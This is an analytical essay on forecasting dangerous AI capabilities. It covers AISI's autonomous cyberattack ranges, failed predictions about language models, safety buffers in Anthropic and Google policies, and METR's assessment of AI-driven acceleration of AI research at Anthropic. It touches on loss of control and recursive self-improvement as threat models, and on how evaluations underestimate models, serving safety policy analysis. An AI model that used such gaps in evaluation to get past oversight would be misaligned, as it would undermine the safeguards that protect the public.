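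Step counts show where a model gets stuck but not why. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the counts whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was losing track of a long plan. The forecast depends on the cause. Developers want agents to follow long plans for ordinary work, so trouble with long plans will probably shrink even if no one trains the next model to hack. A gap in hacking skill may last longer, though someone who has downloaded the model could close it with further training.

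The earlier failures on Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, show why the explanation for a failure matters. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete this simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the parts involving ordinary computers, where its skills were already improving quickly. Someone who knew only the score could have concluded instead that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower. It had also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as often as the earlier version.

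In Active Site's trial, bad advice on cloning materials was a bottleneck, but Rodriguez and colleagues say newer models have removed it. Poor manual skill was also a bottleneck, and the next chatbot may not remove it.

Sometimes a model fails a task for lack of computing power, and an attacker can buy more without waiting for a new model. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found the largest gains from extra computing power where agents could check their own work and recover from mistakes, as they can when they write code. This makes sense, because an agent that notices a failed step can use the extra computing power to try it again.

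Older models had gained little from larger budgets, which AISI attributed to poor planning and poor recovery from failures. From November 2025, newer models began to make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI's explanation was reasonable, but a tester who had assumed that all language models would have these weaknesses would have been wrong within a generation. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a bottleneck can remain even when a new generation is stronger overall.

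### Forecasts that relied on how models work

Some researchers predicted that language models would never achieve certain results because the models work in the wrong way, but several of these predictions soon turned out to be false.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages passing between two islanders. When one islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help. Today's chatbots give sensible answers to made-up emergencies like this one. Bender and Koller could still be right that the chatbots don't grasp the meaning of their answers, but anyone who used the octopus to predict what such systems could do would have been badly misled.

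Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more explicit prediction in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He thought that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains anything so obvious. By about the end of that year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering whether the object would move.

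In talks in 2023, LeCun applied the arithmetic of long tasks to language models' answers in general. A language model writes one token at a time, and LeCun supposed that each token has some small chance e of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. He thought developers couldn't fix this without a different design.

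The formula is right if errors are permanent. In that case, a model that completes six out of ten runs of 100,000 tokens each can make a fatal error only about once in 200,000 tokens. But an agent that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error message and correct it, so its mistakes matter much less than the formula implies. AISI's agents completed attacks of 32 steps, and the strongest did so in most of their attempts. LeCun described a real feature of how models write, but his prediction also assumed, wrongly, that models can't recover from errors.

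These forecasts also show the risk of a threshold that depends on how a model learns. If a company in 2022 had counted models as dangerous only when they learned about the physical world the way people do, it might have exempted every language model, no matter what those models went on to achieve.

Forecasters can extend a trend in results without making assumptions about how models achieve them. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted models' general ratings from their release dates, then used those ratings to predict the models' scores on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. It made separate forecasts for agents with basic prompts and tools and for agents with highly developed ones.

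Predictions based on trends can also be wrong. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make tasks 2.8 times longer and the second 5.9 times longer. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

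The estimated trend also depended on how many tokens AISI allowed for each task. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. So outcome forecasts were also too low, but testers could correct them with the next set of results. Someone who believes models can't do a task because of how they work may see no reason to test them on it.

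### Alarms that go off early

Since neither sort of forecast is reliable, companies have tried to leave a safety buffer, a margin between the test result that raises an alarm and the level of ability that is dangerous. A ten-step task shows why the choice of measure affects this buffer. Suppose a company tests each generation of models once, each generation fails half as often per step as the last, and the company wants to act before a model completes the task 20% of the time.

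If the alarm is set at a 10% completion rate for the whole task, the model that completes 70% of the steps won't trigger it, because it finishes the task only 3% of the time. The next model finishes 20% of the time, so the alarm comes too late. An alarm set at 70% of the individual steps gives the company a full model generation to prepare, though a jump in ability on a single hard step could still eliminate that lead time.

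The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in 2023, included a buffer based on the scale of training. A model was supposed to trigger a warning while it still had no more than one-sixth of the "effective compute" of a dangerous one. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as added computing power. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion from 2024, the company planned to stop offering a model to new customers if it later discovered that its tests had underestimated the model. It expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model from existing customers.

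In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not test for the sixfold buffer. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* guessed that the "yellow line" in the company's evaluations marked the buffer and the "red line" marked the dangerous level, but wasn't sure.

To test for a sixfold buffer, a company has to know what a model trained with six times the effective compute could do. That requires a dependable relationship between scale and success on the dangerous task, and the dispute over sudden jumps is about whether one exists. The company also has to know how much a finished model will improve with further training, better tools and larger budgets. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart, and the second completed The Last Ones twice as many times as the first. A buffer defined by training scale might not have accounted for that change.

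Google plans "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, a result indicating that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. Google intends to test its most powerful models regularly, as well as any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

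Google's rule measures the buffer by the time until the next test, which is more useful to a company than a ratio of computing power because companies need time to prepare safeguards. But to set the alert threshold, Google still has to forecast how much a model could improve before that test. A buffer that would have been generous at the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025 could have been too small by April 2026. If Google knows which step is stopping its current model and whether a larger budget would get the model past it, it can set a lower alert threshold for tasks where the last obstacle looks easy to remove.

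## Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The outcome in these thresholds is faster progress in the company's own models, which the company can observe. With most other thresholds, the company has to forecast a harm that it can't safely stage.

Faster AI research doesn't directly hurt anyone. Anthropic worries that if AI sped up AI research enough, all the other dangers, such as new biological weapons, would "develop very quickly". OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks, including the risk of losing control of the model, could appear faster than its staff can identify and deal with them.

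Getting a model's best performance is also less of a problem for AI research. Criminals may work harder than a company's testers to get help with dangerous biology from a model, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. So Google may use its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside tests of its models.

### What each company would count

| Threshold | What would count | What the company would do |
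|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Log all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' tendencies and report the results |
| Anthropic, acceleration | An observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | The same |
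| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | The same |
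| Google, acceleration | A model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than before | Apply stronger security than for its misuse thresholds, or judge its existing security adequate |
| Google, automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | The same, with a still higher recommended level |

A leading indicator changes before the outcome does, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. OpenAI treats an agent that outperforms the best research scientists as a leading indicator, because such an agent should speed up research once a company uses it. A quicker succession of new models is a lagging indicator, because research must already have sped up. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", allows for either kind of evidence. Google's acceleration level applies only after research has sped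 up.

The companies also differ on how much AI must speed up progress to meet their thresholds. OpenAI gives the example of achieving the improvement from its o1 model to its o3 model in only four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's lagging indicator. Under Google's wording, someone would have to decide whether a doubling is "substantially" faster.

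Google expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' daily work rather than from a single model. If so, testers who examine a new model in isolation could miss the acceleration.

### Twice the progress or twice the productivity

Since April, Anthropic's policy has made clear that the doubling concerns models' abilities, not researchers' productivity. A footnote gives an example with numbers.

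Suppose in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power as the year before, and improves its methods enough to get three times as much out of each unit. Together these make a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two normal years make an 81-fold scaleup, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

AI can speed up the improvement of methods, but it can't easily make computers arrive sooner. If computing power still grows threefold, the company must improve its methods 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) in the year, which is three years of ordinary improvement (3 × 3 × 3). So research on methods must go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

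Researchers would have to become more than three times as productive to achieve this, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of research on methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labour must increase 9-fold to triple the speed of research on methods. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, that research would be √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. In Anthropic's example, methods would then improve about 4.7-fold in a year instead of threefold. The total scale-up would be about 14-fold instead of 9-fold, so overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

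Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly four to nine to double the overall pace of progress at the start, and perhaps by ten to sustain that pace. The multiplier has to keep growing because researchers find the easy improvements sooner and the remaining ones take more work. Cotra calls these figures very uncertain, and they depend heavily on giving labour and computing power equal weight. Tripling the speed would take a 27-fold increase in labour if labour counted for one-third and computing power for two-thirds, but about a fivefold increase if the weights were reversed.

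OpenAI defines its High level in terms closer to productivity, comparing the model to an assistant for every researcher. A company could reach this level long before its overall progress doubled. OpenAI intends it as an earlier milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety work it would need at the Critical level.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Anthropic counts a doubling in the pace of progress only if the automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. This outcome threshold therefore includes a condition on what caused the company's faster progress, though not on how a model reaches its answers.

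Suppose two companies both double their rate of progress, one by buying many more computers and the other by having its models do much of the research. Their models this year may be equally dangerous. But to speed up again next year, the first company has to buy even more computers, while the second gets better researchers each time it finishes a model. This difference matters because much of the feared outcome is still to come. Anthropic's condition accounts for it by requiring that the company also think the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

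The most direct test would be an uplift trial in which a company's own researchers did tasks with or without AI, assigned at random. METR tried something similar with software developers. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In February, METR (2026) judged that developers were probably gaining more from AI by then, but considered its newer data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure the time developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

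Even a perfect trial would measure only productivity on individual tasks. Converting that into a rate of progress would still require a model like Cotra's, which relies on a guess about how much limited computing power slows researchers.

Surveys and counts are easier to carry out but harder to interpret. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Their work then seems much faster without being much more valuable. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (Kwa, 2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Under the equal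 weights above, doubling output would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth.

An analyst can also start from the faster progress and try to rule out causes other than automation. It is fairly easy to check whether computing power or staff numbers grew faster than before, but harder to separate the effect of a new training method from that of automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. An analyst who credited the whole acceleration to automated research would have missed that explanation.

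A single improvement in methods should raise the pace temporarily, whereas automation should keep raising it. An analyst could tell them apart by waiting, but a company that waits may lose the time it needs to prepare. Anthropic's policy avoids some of this difficulty because its test is only whether automation plausibly caused much of the doubling.

### The verdicts of 2026

In February, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 under its old threshold, which covered AI that could do a junior researcher's work. Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached that level. The policy it adopted two weeks later concerns the pace of progress and whether AI could replace all its researchers.

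In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

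By August, Anthropic's estimates were close to the threshold. The company reported publicly that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded two.

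METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "less than 2" was accurate but misled the public about how close the figure was to 2.

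In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Under Google's definition, a model reaches the acceleration level only once progress has sped up substantially, so a company that has seen no significant speed-up has no such model to declare. Anthropic's progress could still have sped up, since companies may automate different amounts of their research.

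### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published a longer assessment on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

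METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

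When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, though they thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it only to 1.2. Anthropic's wording would cover this case, because overall progress has doubled and automation explains most of the increase, but a threshold that required AI to double the pace by itself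 would not.

Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depended on the baseline. Its policy compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. If AI was already helping a lot in 2025, progress during METR's comparison period was too fast to serve as a baseline, and the true acceleration was greater than 1.9. If other factors caused most of the speed-up in 2025, as Anthropic believed, some of that speed-up belongs in the baseline and the true figure is lower. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the public text as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

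Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

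Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that the attribution test is generally harder for outsiders to check than a threshold based only on the pace of progress. A company can publish benchmark scores without telling its rivals much about how it works, but evidence that automation caused the improvement is likely to include details they would like to know, such as which research tasks the company has automated and how. According to Cotra, the redacted material included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

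### Met on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and its investor filings show how quickly its position changed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

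One day earlier, in a safety report for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic had said that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model didn't seem close to replacing its whole research staff. As Zinner notes, this is compatible with the filing, because the report concerns a particular model and the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR says that Anthropic kept it from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

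Anthropic had good reason not to wait for an observed doubling. METR used a year of benchmark results, from October 2025 to October 2026, to estimate the new pace, and its estimate still had a wide interval. In that year Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old rate. A company that began building stronger safeguards only after seeing such evidence would already be a year behind its assumed schedule. OpenAI's lagging indicator could leave a company further behind, because it requires a pace five times that of 2024 to last "several months", and three months at that pace would contain 15 months of progress.

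A leading indicator can also come too late. The pace of progress had roughly doubled while Anthropic's newest model was still far from able to replace all of the company's researchers, a capability that sounds like an early warning of faster progress. METR had objected in May that research might accelerate substantially before full automation, which turned out to describe Anthropic well. OpenAI's indicator, a superhuman research agent, might have the same weakness, since large numbers of less impressive agents can speed up research first.

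Acting on an expectation requires a theory of how AI companies make progress. People who think computing power for experiments limits research will expect each improvement in AI researchers to add less than the one before, while those who think labour is the main constraint will expect the gains to compound. Both groups can accept METR's figure of 1.9 and still predict very different paces for next year.

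METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, according to Lorica. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Mowshowitz adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

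Several researchers relied on theories about how language models work to say that the models would never do things that they soon did. Anthropic's theory about how companies make progress could be just as wrong. But the researchers' theories gave people a reason not to prepare, while Anthropic used its theory to declare early that a threshold had been reached. If Anthropic is mistaken, it will have spent money on precautions sooner than it needed to.

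### False alarms

Critics of leading indicators can reply that many of them would have given false alarms. A company that judged progress by merged code would have reported an eightfold increase, and Cotra cites informal reports in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from internal models at about twelvefold. METR estimates that actual progress increased about twofold. The AI tools of early 2025 also made the developers METR studied slower.

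Suppose one generation of models in ten will double the pace, and a leading indicator goes off for 90% of those generations and 30% of the others. Out of 100 generations, the company would get nine true alarms and 27 false ones, so three in four would be false. Acting on all 36 would still be worthwhile if the preparations worked and the harm from being unprepared for a doubling were more than four times the burden of preparing for one.

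The consequences of a false alarm therefore depend on what the company has promised to do. A Critical finding would interrupt OpenAI's development work, which gives the company a strong reason to demand solid evidence first. Anthropic's plans for its threshold consist of logging, security projects, tests and reports, and it says it can't commit to following its more demanding industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic can declare the threshold met on a forecast because the declaration doesn't stop its research, but this also limits how much protection the early declaration provides.

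Google's framework allows the company to change an alert threshold if a model reaches it but further analysis finds that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. This keeps staff from ignoring an alert that every new model triggers. Raising the threshold is riskier for AI research than for biology because the pace of progress can change between tests, so a company that has just raised it may have less warning than it thinks.

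Anthropic mentions another option in its policy: adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. For example, a company could start logging all its AI development when its models write most of its code, but wait for stronger evidence that overall progress has sped up before adopting its most expensive security. It would lose little if the early sign proved misleading, and it would already have the logs needed to find out whether automation caused any speedup.
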